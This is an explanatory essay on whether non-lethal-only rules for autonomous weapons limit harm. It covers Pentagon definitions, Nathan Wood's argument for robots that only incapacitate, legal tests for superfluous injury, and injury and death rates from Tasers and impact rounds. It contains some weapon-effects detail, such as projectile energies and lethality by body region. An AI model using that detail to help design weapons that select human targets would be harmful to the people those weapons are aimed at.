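# Non-lethal-only rules for autonomous weapons and the harm they allow

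## What the rule says and what it would mean for it to limit harm

A non-lethal-only rule for autonomous weapons would allow a machine that picks its own targets to incapacitate people but not to aim at killing them. For example, a sentry robot on the fence of an army supply depot uses cameras to decide which of the people approaching are intruders, and shoots at them without waiting for a soldier's approval. It carries only sponge-tipped rounds, which should hurt enough to stop someone and leave nothing worse than a bruise. Some engineers, officials and philosophers favour such weapons. Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, argues that robots as capable as their advocates promise would have no need to kill anyone.

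Such a rule should make each shot less dangerous than a rifle bullet. It is harder to say whether the rule limits the harm the robot does over a year at the fence. That depends on exactly what the rule restricts and what "limits" means.

No public casualty record seems to exist for a robot of this kind. The closest weapons in service are Israel's remote-controlled guns in the West Bank. Soldiers inside a guard tower fire them at selected targets by pressing a button, and the army says it loads only crowd-control munitions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). The guns stand over a Palestinian refugee camp and in a flashpoint city, and they use artificial intelligence to track targets, according to the Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. They offer some evidence about what gas and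 sponge rounds do when fired remotely, but none about how often, or at whom, a machine would fire by itself, because soldiers still decide whom to shoot.

### The weapon and the rule

The US Department of Defense has official definitions of both "autonomous weapon system" and "non-lethal weapon". Its directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can stop is still autonomous if it does not have to wait for the operator before engaging a target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may track them, rank them or time the shot. Based on the reported facts, the West Bank guns are semi-autonomous and the depot sentry is autonomous.

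Other writers define autonomous weapons differently. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus separates "on-the-loop" weapons, whose operator stands by to override them, from "out-of-the-loop" weapons, which have no operator once deployed. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he counts only out-of-the-loop weapons as truly autonomous. The American definition includes both kinds because it is based on the operator's role, not the sophistication of the technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out. International forums have no agreed definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, and the word "lethal" is itself disputed at the UN. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no settled meaning even for "autonomous weapons".

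The American wording may soon change. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews afterward, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still carried the January 2023 text, and no replacement seems to be public as of early December.

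That text's definition of autonomy does not depend on whether a weapon kills. The directive covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force", where kinetic force means the force of a moving object such as a bullet. It exempts non-lethal autonomous weapons from review by senior officials if they use non-kinetic force against equipment. The depot sentry fires projectiles and targets people, either of which would rule out the exemption. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before the army fielded it.

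A separate directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013, last amended in 2018), defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate targeted personnel or materiel immediately" while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage to property. Its glossary defines "incapacitate" as disabling or degrading some function of the target to make it ineffective.

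That definition concerns only what the designers were trying to do and how soldiers mostly use the weapon. It sets no numerical limit on deaths. A weapon that killed one person in a thousand could meet it, and so could one that killed one in fifty, if its makers had honestly tried to keep deaths down. The department's policy is that non-lethal weapons "do not, and are not intended to, eliminate risk of those actions entirely", where "those actions" are death, serious injury and unwanted damage. A companion Department of Defense instruction on measuring how these weapons affect people likewise does not require a "zero probability" of death or permanent injury.

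"Less-lethal weapon" is therefore the better name for a weapon designed to incapacitate or repel people, with a low but nonzero chance of killing them. "Non-lethal" can then be reserved for the rule. A non-lethal-only constraint allows a weapon to incapacitate people but forbids attacks meant to kill them. Engineers can build this constraint into the weapon, or commanders can impose it on the weapon's use.

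The United States has many less-lethal weapons but has not adopted a non-lethal-only rule. Under Department of Defense policy, having less-lethal weapons available does not oblige anyone to use them, raise the standard for using force, or restrict lethal force that the rules of engagement already allow. Troops may also use them alongside lethal weapons to make those more effective. For example, firing a sponge round to drive a man out from behind a wall and into a rifleman's view is consistent with the policy if the laws of war permit the rifleman's shot.

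The constraint covers only intended killing, even where an army adopts it in full, because it limits only what a weapon may aim to do. Leveringhaus observes that any weapon can also kill as a side effect of its operation, and regards such deaths as the graver moral problem with autonomous weapons because nobody can predict well how these weapons will behave.

### Where engineers can put the limit

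Designers could build the constraint into what the weapon fires, how it aims, or the goal its software is given. These approaches fail in different ways, and people who speak of "non-lethal robots" do not always make clear which they mean.

The simplest rule limits the payload, so that the machine carries nothing that can easily kill. An Israeli army spokesman described such a limit for a turret over a checkpoint in Hebron, telling *Haaretz* that the trial "does not include remote control of live gunfire", according to VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*. The turret can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. A payload limit works even if the software is bad. If the depot sentry mistakes a farmer for a raider, it fires a sponge round at him instead of a bullet. But the limit lasts only as long as nobody loads something else, and the spokesman was describing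 the scope of a trial, which the army could later widen.

A designer can instead leave the weapon able to kill and write software that aims for less dangerous effects. The robot might shoot at legs, hold fire at very short range, or weaken an electric shock for a small person. How well this form of the rule limits harm depends on the robot's sensors and code. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive lists many causes of weapon system failure, including coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unforeseen situations. Each of these could turn a shot at the thigh into a shot at the chest, and even a bullet in the thigh can kill.

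The constraint can also take the form of an objective that penalises deaths. Here the software scores each possible action and picks the best, and a risk of death lowers the score. Suppose that a shot has a value *g* for the mission and a probability *p* of killing someone, and that the designers set a penalty *λ* for each death. The robot fires when

*g* > *λ* × *p*.

With a penalty of 1,000 and a one per cent risk of death, the shot carries an expected penalty of 10 points, and the robot fires whenever stopping the intruder is worth more than that. The penalty therefore discourages risky shots without forbidding them, and raising it makes them rarer. An infinite penalty would stop the robot from ever firing, because every less-lethal weapon carries some risk. The department similarly defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still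 meeting the mission's objectives, not as achieving "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The robot also has to estimate *p* for itself, and if its estimate is too low, it will shoot too readily while its score looks excellent.

A designer can use all three at once. A payload limit is the easiest for an outsider to check, since an inspector can open the magazine.

### Adding up the harm

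Total harm means all the deaths and serious injuries that follow from deploying a system, including those that the weapon's effect did not cause directly. A simple piece of accounting splits it up:

**total harm = number of uses × people affected per use × harm per use + harm that follows from incapacitation**

The *number of uses* is how many times the weapon fires during the whole deployment. No operator chooses this number for an autonomous weapon, because the machine decides when to fire. Leveringhaus notes that even when a machine has a fixed category of target, people are unsure where, when and at which target it will strike.

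*People affected per use* is the number of people one use reaches, including people the machine was not aiming at. A sponge round usually hits one person, but gas can reach many. Residents of the Al Arub camp told reporters that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the whole hillside in gas, and a shopkeeper there, Hussein al Muzyeen, described keeping doors and windows shut, the Los Angeles Times reported. These are residents' accounts rather than measurements, but gas that spreads that way reaches many people who never came near a protest.

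*Harm per use* is the probability that one use of the weapon on one person causes death or serious injury. It has to be an average over everyone the weapon affects in the field, or the multiplication gives the wrong total. A figure from a test range may be too low if the sentry mostly fires at close quarters, or at people more fragile than the test assumed. The choice of targets therefore affects the total through this average as well as through the number of people.

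*Harm that follows from incapacitation* covers deaths and serious injuries that the weapon exposes people to but does not itself inflict. A skull fracture from the sponge round belongs under harm per use. If the round knocks a man into a canal and he drowns, his death belongs here. So does the death of a stunned man if a soldier then shoots him. The Department of Defense intends its less-lethal weapons to have "reversible effects", which it usually measures by how much time and effort the target's recovery takes. That is a reasonable way to rate a weapon, but it does not measure whether anyone will be there to help the target recover.

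A non-lethal-only constraint directly affects only one of these terms, harm per use. It doesn't cap how often the robot fires or how many people each use reaches, and it doesn't require anyone to pull the man out of the canal. It may well indirectly raise or lower those other terms.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. They describe a year at the depot fence and leave out harm that follows from incapacitation.

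| Sentry | Uses | People affected per use | Harm per use | Expected deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Sponge rounds, fired as often as the rifle | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Sponge rounds, fired freely | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Tear gas | 100 | 200 | 0.0005 | 10 |

Sponge rounds are fifty times safer than rifle bullets in this example, so the sentry can fire fifty times as often (500 times in the year) before it does as much direct harm as the rifle would have. Gas is a thousand times safer per person than the rifle but does more total harm, because each canister reaches 200 people. Real figures could make these gaps much wider or close them. In either case, the rule lowers direct harm if the number of uses multiplied by the number of people affected per use grows by a smaller factor than the harm per person shrinks.

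### What "bounded" can mean

Defenders of the rule sometimes claim that it limits the harm from autonomous weapons. They could mean that it limits the harm from the worst single use, limits the expected total harm, or leads to less harm than there would be without it.

A ceiling on the worst single use guarantees that no single firing can do more than a fixed amount of harm, for instance that no shot has more than a one per cent chance of killing or seriously injuring someone. A payload limit comes closest to providing this guarantee, and an engineer can largely check it before the weapon leaves the factory. The guarantee is easier to make for a projectile that hits one person than for gas, because the worst case for gas depends on who is in the room.

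A ceiling on the expected total limits the deaths and serious injuries that a whole deployment should cause on average, though any particular year may turn out worse. A ceiling on the risk of each use does not limit that total. If each shot has a one per cent chance of causing a death or serious injury, 1,000 shots will cause about 10 and 10,000 shots about 100, even though every shot is within its limit. Limiting the total also requires capping the number of uses and the number of people each use affects, and dealing with the harm that comes afterwards.

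The claim that a robot does less harm than the alternative is different again, because it also depends on facts about the alternative. Israel makes this kind of claim when it defends its turrets by saying the technology saves both Israeli and Palestinian lives, the Associated Press reported. Whether that is true depends on what soldiers at those two sites would have done without the guns and how many people on either side would have died.

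A weapon can meet some of the three and fail the others, in almost any combination. The freely firing sponge-round sentry in the table stays under a ceiling on each use, but it has no ceiling on its total and does worse than the rifle sentry. If it replaced a platoon that would have seriously hurt or killed 20 people in the same year, it would do better than the alternative, but its total would still have no ceiling. A sentry that releases one gas canister a year into a crowded stairwell could have a tiny expected total and a terrible worst case. A robot limited to twenty sponge rounds a year, at a gate where the guards used to turn people away by talking to them, would satisfy both ceilings and still hurt more people than the guards did.

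## The argument for autonomous weapons that only incapacitate

For the sake of argument, Wood, a philosopher writing at Ghent University, accepts everything that advocates of lethal robots promise, then argues that these promises make lethal robots indefensible. Most of the promises come from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A robot would aim better than a soldier and process information faster. It would feel no anger, which matters because angry American troops in Iraq were about twice as likely to behave unethically, according to an army survey that Wood cites. Because it has no life to protect, it could also move closer or wait until it was certain that a boy was holding a rifle and not a toy.

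### From better robots to fewer deaths

An army fights to stop enemy soldiers from fighting. In military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or alive, so an army can in principle inflict all the casualties it needs without killing anyone. Needless killing is wrong. A robot that can choose its spot and take its time would rarely need to kill, and Wood concludes that engineers should not build it to kill. It should shoot at the limbs or lower torso, or disable people in some other way that is unlikely to kill them.

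Wood treats insurgents separately. If a government calls them criminals, it owes them an arrest and a trial, just as police raiding a mafia hideout have to try to take the gangsters alive. If the government treats them as ordinary combatants, the first argument applies too. Either way, he says, a bullet through the knee will keep an insurgent on the ground until someone can make the arrest.

Wood accepts that killing is sometimes the only way to prevent something worse. In those cases the robot should request permission from a human overseer, which makes it briefly semi-autonomous. If nobody answers in time, it can still act, but not in a way that it predicts will kill. Some fights, such as air combat, move too fast for such requests, so Wood lets the overseer permit in advance whatever force the robot judges appropriate.

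That last provision weakens the proposal considerably, because a robot with blanket permission is a lethal autonomous weapon under the American definition. Wood puts no time limit on the permission, so a commander could grant it at the start of every patrol.

Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, raises two other doubts about robots that "phone home". Contacting a human takes time and a working radio link, and armies want autonomous weapons largely because they can operate when either is lacking. Sparrow also doubts that a machine unable to settle an ethical question can be trusted to recognise one. This second doubt applies less to Wood's version, where the robot contacts a human whenever it predicts that it will kill, and so has to estimate a risk rather than recognise a dilemma. But if it underestimates the risk, it will shoot without contacting anyone.

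### The ban on superfluous injury

Wood also thinks lethal robots would probably be illegal. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments gave up small explosive projectiles. Its preamble states that war's only legitimate object is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons exceed this object if they "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, *New wars, new weapons*, 2002). Article 35(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

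Wood interprets unnecessary suffering to include death when disabling the enemy would have been enough. He stresses that these rules concern weapons and don't require a rifleman to aim at an enemy's legs. But a robot is a weapon, so the law applies to how its engineers built it.

The argument's weak point is the word "inevitable". A robot firing ordinary rifle bullets makes death no more inevitable than a rifle does, unless its aim counts as part of the weapon. There is a decent case that it should. In *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, the Red Cross surgeon Robin Coupland (1998) separates the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of how people use it. A rifle's user decides whether to aim at the head, but a robot's software makes that decision, and the software is part of the design.

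Coupland was trying to give "superfluous injury" a medical meaning. The SIrUS Project, which takes its name from the phrase, combined military publications with Red Cross records on 26,636 war-wounded people. Its experts proposed that a weapon should count as causing superfluous injury if its design foreseeably produces any of these:

1. a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement
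2. death in the field for more than 25 per cent of those injured, or death in hospital for more than 5 per cent
3. very large wounds, grade 3 on the Red Cross scale
4. effects for which no proven treatment exists.

Wood relies on the second criterion. A very accurate robot that shot at heads and chests would probably kill far more than a quarter of its targets in the field, and he suggests that this alone might make it unlawful. But the criterion supports much less than he concludes. The experts set the limits slightly above the harm that conventional weapons cause so that ordinary rifles would pass, and a robot that killed one in five of the people it hit would also pass.

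The criteria aren't law either. Daoust and colleagues report that government experts discussed them in Switzerland in January 2001 and did not broadly accept the specific proposals. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003) explains why. McClelland, who reviewed land weapons for the British army, objected that the project measured injuries without accounting for the military purpose they served, and so provided "only half the equation". The International Court of Justice also considers military purpose, defining unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives".

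Wood's argument therefore depends on whether killing achieves anything that disabling does not. He concedes that if lethal robots fight more effectively, he has no direct answer on grounds of necessity. He falls back on Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. A state that wants lethal robots would have to show that the benefit of lethality justifies the extra deaths, and that a human could not make the decision instead. This seems the most durable part of his case, though it postpones the answer and does not permanently rule out lethal robots. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it reviews its weapons anyway.

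Lawyers also disagree about whether soldiers have a duty to spare enemies they could capture or disable. Wood cites Chris Mayer's 2013 chapter on non-lethal weapons and combatants' rights for the view that an army able to inflict casualties without killing must do so. Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, similarly argues that states agreed to important restraints on deadly force against combatants. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) reject such a duty in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*. Wood's legal claim is about weapons, so it does not depend on this dispute. He still maintains that being a combatant does not make someone a lawful target when the violence serves no military need.

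### What a bullet in the leg does

Hospital records can help test the proposal to shoot at limbs. They come from shootings by people, so they can show what a bullet does after it hits someone's leg, but not how reliably a robot would hit a running man's leg.

Leg wounds kill much less often than wounds higher up the body. *Epidemiology of firearm injuries in a Scandinavian trauma center* reports that 12.8 per cent of gunshot patients at a Swedish hospital died within 30 days. The legs were the most common site of injury, yet 23 of the 24 patients who died on the first day had wounds to the head, neck or chest. In the Nigerian hospital series described in *Gunshot injuries*, all three patients who died had wounds to the head or trunk. Most of the wounds in that series were to the limbs, which the doctors attribute largely to robbers and kidnappers who shoot to immobilise their victims, a practice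 close to Wood's rule.

A shot to a limb is most dangerous when it hits a large blood vessel. Penetrating injuries to these vessels kill 2.8 per cent of patients, according to *The Utility of Therapeutic Anticoagulation in the Perioperative Period*, a medical review. Another study in that review found 5.4 per cent, and linked the deaths to patients who arrived more than eight hours after the injury. Limb wounds that miss the vessels should be less deadly. Wood also suggests the lower torso. *Analytical review of 664 cases of penetrating buttock trauma* reports that gunshots to the buttock killed 10 of 457 patients (2.2 per cent). A shot that strays upward into the abdomen is more dangerous. Among the Swedish patients who died with torn major vessels, the tears were most often in the abdomen.

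All these figures leave out people who bled to death before they reached a doctor. In the eastern Congo, gunshot patients took 4.9 days on average to reach the hospital described in *Fatal and nonfatal firearm injuries in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo*, and 48 per cent had leg wounds. Anyone bleeding heavily from the thigh was unlikely to live long enough to enter those records. Wood concedes that "non-lethal" wounds can kill and that help may not come in time. He replies, fairly, that this is no reason to build robots that aim to kill. Still, the death rate from leg shots depends on where the robot is fighting.

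Survivors can also have serious injuries that take a long time to heal. Of the Congolese patients, 61.5 per cent had an open fracture, and half stayed in hospital for more than a month. During the protests in Gaza in 2018 and 2019, 41 per cent of the casualties had gunshot wounds to the lower limb, and recovery from such injuries often takes up to two years, according to *The integration of ortho-plastic limb salvage teams in the humanitarian response*. Clinicians interviewed for *Rebuilding Gaza's health system* described thousands of complicated limb injuries from snipers' bullets that damaged bone, blood vessels and nerves at once.

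A shattered knee is a serious injury, so a robot that fires rifle bullets into knees has a harm per use close to 1, about the same as any other rifle. It kills fewer people, which is a major benefit. But it probably wouldn't count as a non-lethal weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because the injuries are permanent.

A robot programmed to hit knees may also fail the medical test that Wood cites against lethal robots. According to Coupland, conventional weapons do not foreseeably injure one specific part of the body. Buried anti-personnel mines do, because they take off the foot or leg, and this is partly why they fail the first SIrUS criterion. The robot would be similar. Coupland also answers the claim that blinding soldiers is kinder than killing them by pointing out that conventional weapons leave many of their victims alive. Likewise, some of the people whom the robot cripples would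 have recovered fully from an ordinary soldier's bullet.

Wood's argument works better with sponge rounds or electric shocks, which would avoid much of this trouble. An army could not simply switch to gas, because the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of incapacitating chemicals as a method of warfare. Soldiers may therefore shoot an enemy but may not use gas to put him briefly to sleep. Stanford Law School's *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* discusses the puzzle that such rules create.

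### Machines that aim at the weapon

John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, proposed an alternative in his slides *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. Machines acting alone may target only other machines and weapons. If a person has to be the target, a human operator takes over, using a "dial-a-level" control that changes how much the machine does by itself. The machine would warn the enemy that it was about to destroy his weapon, and might use non-lethal devices to drive him away from it. Wood borrows Canning's later image of a "dream machine" that takes a soldier's rifle, saws it in half and wishes him a nice day.

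Canning's original plan was harsher than that. He acknowledges that people may still die as a secondary consequence, and that an enemy who keeps using his weapon would die with it. He also wants the machines to carry lethal weapons and destroy the source of any incoming fire. As precedents he lists systems that the Navy and Army already had, including the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. But the list also includes an anti-ship missile and a mine that releases a torpedo at submarines, and both attack vessels with crews. Canning's rule therefore restricts what the machine aims at but doesn't limit how many people die when it fires.

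### If nobody died, would it still be wrong?

Some critics object to a machine taking part in choosing human targets, whatever it then does to them. Maya Brehm makes this argument in *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for the campaign organisation Article 36. In the weapons she describes, sensors collect data about a person, software compares the data with a stored profile, and the weapon applies force without a human first looking at the data. Brehm argues that this treats people as objects, that nobody can give the victim a proper reason for the attack, and that profiles based on traits such as sex or age produce unjust results. Clearing an area for the weapon to operate in only creates a new problem, because anyone found inside may have to prove that they aren't a target.

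Brehm therefore rejects a 2019 German army proposal to exempt systems using "non-" or "less-lethal" force from a ban. Her objection still largely applies under Wood's rule, because a sentry that fires sponge rounds sorts people by the same profiles as a lethal one. But some of the reasoning she draws on is specifically about killing, such as the principle that a human must make the decision to use lethal force. Wood thinks that passing lethal decisions to a person would ease many of these worries, and notes that arguments from dignity depend on intuitions that not everyone shares.

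Sparrow's version begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, in a way that he could recognise as directed at him. When a robot picks the target, it seems that nobody has decided whether this particular man should die. But Sparrow points out that an officer who launches a cruise missile doesn't know whom it will kill either, and that one can regard the robot as the officer's tool. He therefore rests the argument on convention. In his view, most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for human life, and such a widely shared feeling can itself settle what counts as disrespect. He admits that this makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but thinks it strong enough to justify a ban.

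It is unclear how much of this applies to a robot that only stuns people. Sparrow writes about killing, and the public opinion he cites is hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. People might mind a robot with a Taser less. But he also draws a comparison with the mutilation of corpses, which is wrong although it causes the dead no suffering, so the objection need not depend on injury. Either way, the objection is to treating the rule as a complete answer, and it has little bearing on whether the rule limits deaths and injuries.

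### The assumption about the number of shots

Wood claims that a non-lethal robot will on average cause far fewer deaths than one that can decide to kill. That follows if both robots fire on the same occasions, but some evidence on police weapons suggests that the non-lethal one might fire more often.

The proposals themselves give reason to expect more use. Canning wanted to free the Navy from keeping an operator "welded" to each armed machine, and thought fully autonomous weapons could not be widely used without his restriction. Wood recommends small drones with light firearms partly because they cost much less than drones with $117,000 missiles, so an army could deploy more of them. The range of targets may also grow. Gross (2015), in *Nonlethal Weapons, Noncombatant Immunity, and the Principle of Participatory Liability*, considers the argument that civilians who help sustain a war effort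 are liable to non-lethal force, though the law protects them from direct attack. Sparrow adds that robots of every kind make war more likely, because they reduce the risk to the side that sends them.

If soldiers' rifle fire kills 25 of every 100 people it hits, and a robot's leg shots kill 3 of every 100, the robot could shoot about eight times as many people before it caused as many deaths. For every 100 people the soldiers shot, they would leave 75 wounded survivors, while the robot would leave around 800 people with bullet wounds in their legs for the same number of deaths.

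Wood could reply that the principle of necessity forbids needless wounding as well as needless killing, so the extra shots would also be unlawful. But he has already rejected telling robots to use the minimum force necessary, because he thinks judging what is necessary is too hard for them. A ban on aiming to kill is easier to program because it leaves out that judgement, but it also leaves the robot with no rule about when not to shoot someone in the leg.

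## How often weapons meant not to kill do kill or injure

Wood would give his robots firearms, but a sentry like the one at the depot fence would more likely carry weapons that police already use. Conducted electrical weapons, such as the Taser, incapacitate people with pulses of electricity. Kinetic impact projectiles are rubber, plastic, foam or bean-bag rounds meant to hurt without penetrating. Riot control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, are chemical irritants whose effects are meant to pass soon after exposure ends.

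The best evidence on harm per use comes from police and hospital records of many thousands of people hit by these weapons. In every case a person aimed and fired the weapon. A foam round breaks a rib in the same way whoever fires it, so the evidence about wounds also applies to robots. The average rates of harm apply only if the robot shoots similar people, from similar distances and as many times in a row.

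### What developers test

Developers can't shoot people with bean bags to find out when they kill, so they fire them at cadavers, gelatine and artificial chests. They measure a physical quantity and work out how the chance of injury rises with it. For wounds that break the skin, one such quantity is energy density, the projectile's energy divided by the area it strikes.

The most common bean bag in a survey of North American police, Hubbs and Klinger (2004), *Impact Munitions Data Base of Use and Effects*, is a two-inch cloth square holding 40 grams of lead shot. It leaves the gun at about 91 metres per second, which works out to about 167 joules of kinetic energy. A close-range version leaves the gun about a quarter slower and carries only 98 joules. A bag that lands flat spreads its energy over about 26 square centimetres, while one that lands on its edge concentrates it on a much smaller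 area.

Developers can quote a threshold, such as the energy density that gives a 50 per cent risk of penetrating the skin. *Evaluation of Skin Penetration from Less Lethal Impact Munitions* explains that this threshold varies across the body with the muscle, fat and bone underneath.

To get one figure for the weapon, developers need to know where the rounds will land:

**risk of significant injury = sum, over all parts of the body, of (chance of hitting that part × chance that such a hit causes a significant injury)**

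Suppose that 90 per cent of rounds hit the thigh, where 1 per cent of hits cause a significant injury, and the other 10 per cent go astray and hit the chest, where 12 per cent do. The thigh hits contribute 0.9 percentage points and the chest hits 1.2, so the total risk is 2.1 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the stray shots. A limit on acceptable risk applies to this total, and it means little unless the developer also states the firing distance, the shooter's accuracy and what counts as "significant".

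Electrical weapons leave most healthy people unharmed, so researchers can test them on volunteers. Forensic pathologists in Copenhagen summarised this research in the introduction to a review of injuries from police use of force, *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025). The volunteers' heart rate, blood pressure and blood chemistry did not change significantly after a shock. But nearly all the trials tested healthy people in safe clinical settings, whereas police officers also shock people who are ill, exhausted from a struggle or high on cocaine. Manufacturers paid for several of the trials.

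Suppose one in every 100 people whom the police shock has a heart condition, and the shock kills one in 100 of those people and nobody else. The weapon would then kill 100 people per million uses. Trials that excluded people with heart conditions would record no deaths, however many volunteers took part.

### What a record without deaths proves

Even if the volunteers do resemble the later targets, a trial without deaths proves less than it seems to. If each use kills with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a record without deaths became surprising, and by convention they draw the line at a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

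*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the death rate with 95 per cent confidence.

After 10,000 uses of a weapon without a death, its death rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would kill about 300 people. To show with the same confidence that a weapon kills fewer than one person per million uses, developers would need about three million uses without a death.

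Studies of real shootings are often small. *Injury patterns of less lethal kinetic impact projectiles* (Beatty, Stopyra and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 33 police uses of projectiles. In 32 of them the person had mild injuries or none, one person needed hospital treatment, and nobody died. The researchers conclude that significant injury is rare. That may well be true, but 33 uses without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 9 per cent.

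### Electrical weapons in police hands

Nielsen and colleagues found 19 studies, mostly American, of injuries from police force, covering 117,789 incidents. They averaged the injury rates, giving more weight to studies with more incidents, and repeated the calculation using only the studies they rated as high quality.

| Kind of force | People injured, all studies | People injured, high-quality studies |
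|---|---|---|
| Electrical weapon | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |

The ranking changes a lot between the columns. Physical force has the highest injury rate when all the studies count, but a lower rate than batons in the high-quality ones. The high-quality figure for dogs depends on a single study. The rate for electrical weapons is about a quarter in both columns, but it ranges from 0 to 75.6 per cent across individual studies.

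Differences in counting probably account for much of this range. A Taser fires small darts that pierce the skin, so almost everyone it hits has at least a tiny wound. Two of the studies clearly excluded these punctures, and it is unclear whether the others did. In most studies, police officers recorded the injuries on official forms. Some forces recorded an injury against every weapon used in an incident, whichever one had caused it. Others may have counted times when an officer drew the weapon without firing it.

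The rest may reflect real differences in use. A force that uses Tasers on mildly resistant people instead of wrestling with them will record fewer injuries than one that keeps Tasers for armed or drugged people. Nielsen and colleagues think this could also explain why injuries seem to fall when police are allowed to use Tasers more freely.

William Bozeman and colleagues (2009) had doctors use police and medical records to grade the injuries of 1,201 Americans whom police had shocked. About 22 per cent had mild injuries, such as dart wounds, bruises and small burns. Three had more serious injuries, which included bleeding inside the skull and a breakdown of muscle tissue. Head injuries are predictable because shock weapons make people lose control of their muscles, and most people fall when that happens.

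Three in 1,201 is a harm rate of 0.25 per cent per use, not counting any deaths. A robot with a Taser would probably do similar harm if it shocked similar people once each on similar ground, but it would do more harm if it shocked them on a staircase.

### Deaths after a shock

Two of the 1,201 people in Bozeman's study also died. Both had struggled hard with the police, and they collapsed 5 and 20 minutes after the shock. One had a diseased heart and had taken cocaine, and the other had antipsychotic drugs in their blood. The medical examiner ruled that the weapon had not contributed to either death, though Nielsen and colleagues note that the study does not identify what did.

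If the examiner was right, the shock caused no deaths in the study's 1,201 uses, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 death in 400 uses. If the shock killed both people, the estimated rate is 1 in 600, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 1 in 190.

National counts also leave this question open. In 2017, Reuters journalists counted 1,005 deaths in the United States after police had used Tasers, often together with other force. Coroners and medical examiners had listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of them. Axon, the maker of Tasers, acknowledged only 24 Taser deaths, 18 from falls and six from fires started by a spark. The Associated Press counted 1,036 deaths between 2012 and 2021 after police used force that was not supposed to kill, including physical holds as well as Tasers. Medical officials had blamed the force at least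 partly in about half of those cases. The two lists overlap, so their totals can't be added together, and neither counts the times police used force and nobody died.

Specialists also disagree about whether a Taser shock can stop the heart. The cardiologist Douglas Zipes argued in the journal *Circulation* in 2012 that it can. Two years later Mark Kroll, a biomedical engineer on the manufacturer's board, and his colleagues challenged the link in the same journal. Deaths outside the laboratory are hard to attribute to the shock because the person has often been running, fighting and taking drugs, and several officers may have been kneeling on them. Some medical examiners blamed such deaths on "excited delirium", a supposed state of fatal agitation that leading American medical associations no longer recognise.

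Sedation can add another possible cause of death or injury. In a 2020 lawsuit, a Minnesota paramedic claimed that police had pressured him to give someone the sedative ketamine during an arrest, according to *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence*.

A death certificate names a medical cause, so it is imperfect evidence of total harm, which depends on whether the person would have lived if nobody had fired the weapon. If a man with a weak heart would have survived handcuffs but not a shock, both heart disease and the shock killed him, and his death counts towards the weapon's total. A death that would have happened anyway does not count, even if the darts were still in the man's chest. Investigators can rarely tell these cases apart, so it is better to give a range. In Bozeman's study, harm per use lies between 0.25 per cent, if the shocks killed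 neither of the two people who died, and 0.4 per cent, if they killed both.

### Rubber, foam and bean-bag rounds

Projectiles do more damage. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, a review by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues of medical literature from 1990 to 2017, covers 26 studies describing 1,984 injured people. Fifty-three of them (3 per cent) died, and 300 (15 per cent) were permanently disabled. The survivors had 2,135 injuries, of which 71 per cent were severe, defined in the review as needing professional medical care.

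Outcomes depended heavily on where the round hit. Hits to the head and neck caused about half the deaths and more than four-fifths of the permanent disabilities. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in blindness. Only 7 of 738 injuries to the arms and legs caused a lasting disability, although one person died when a severe knee injury sent an air bubble to the lungs. Eight of the studies reported shots from closer than the recommended distance or linked distance to severity. Most of the disabilities (237 of 300) came from rounds that contained metal, including bean bags full of lead, so the figures probably overstate the harm from a robot that fires only sponge rounds.

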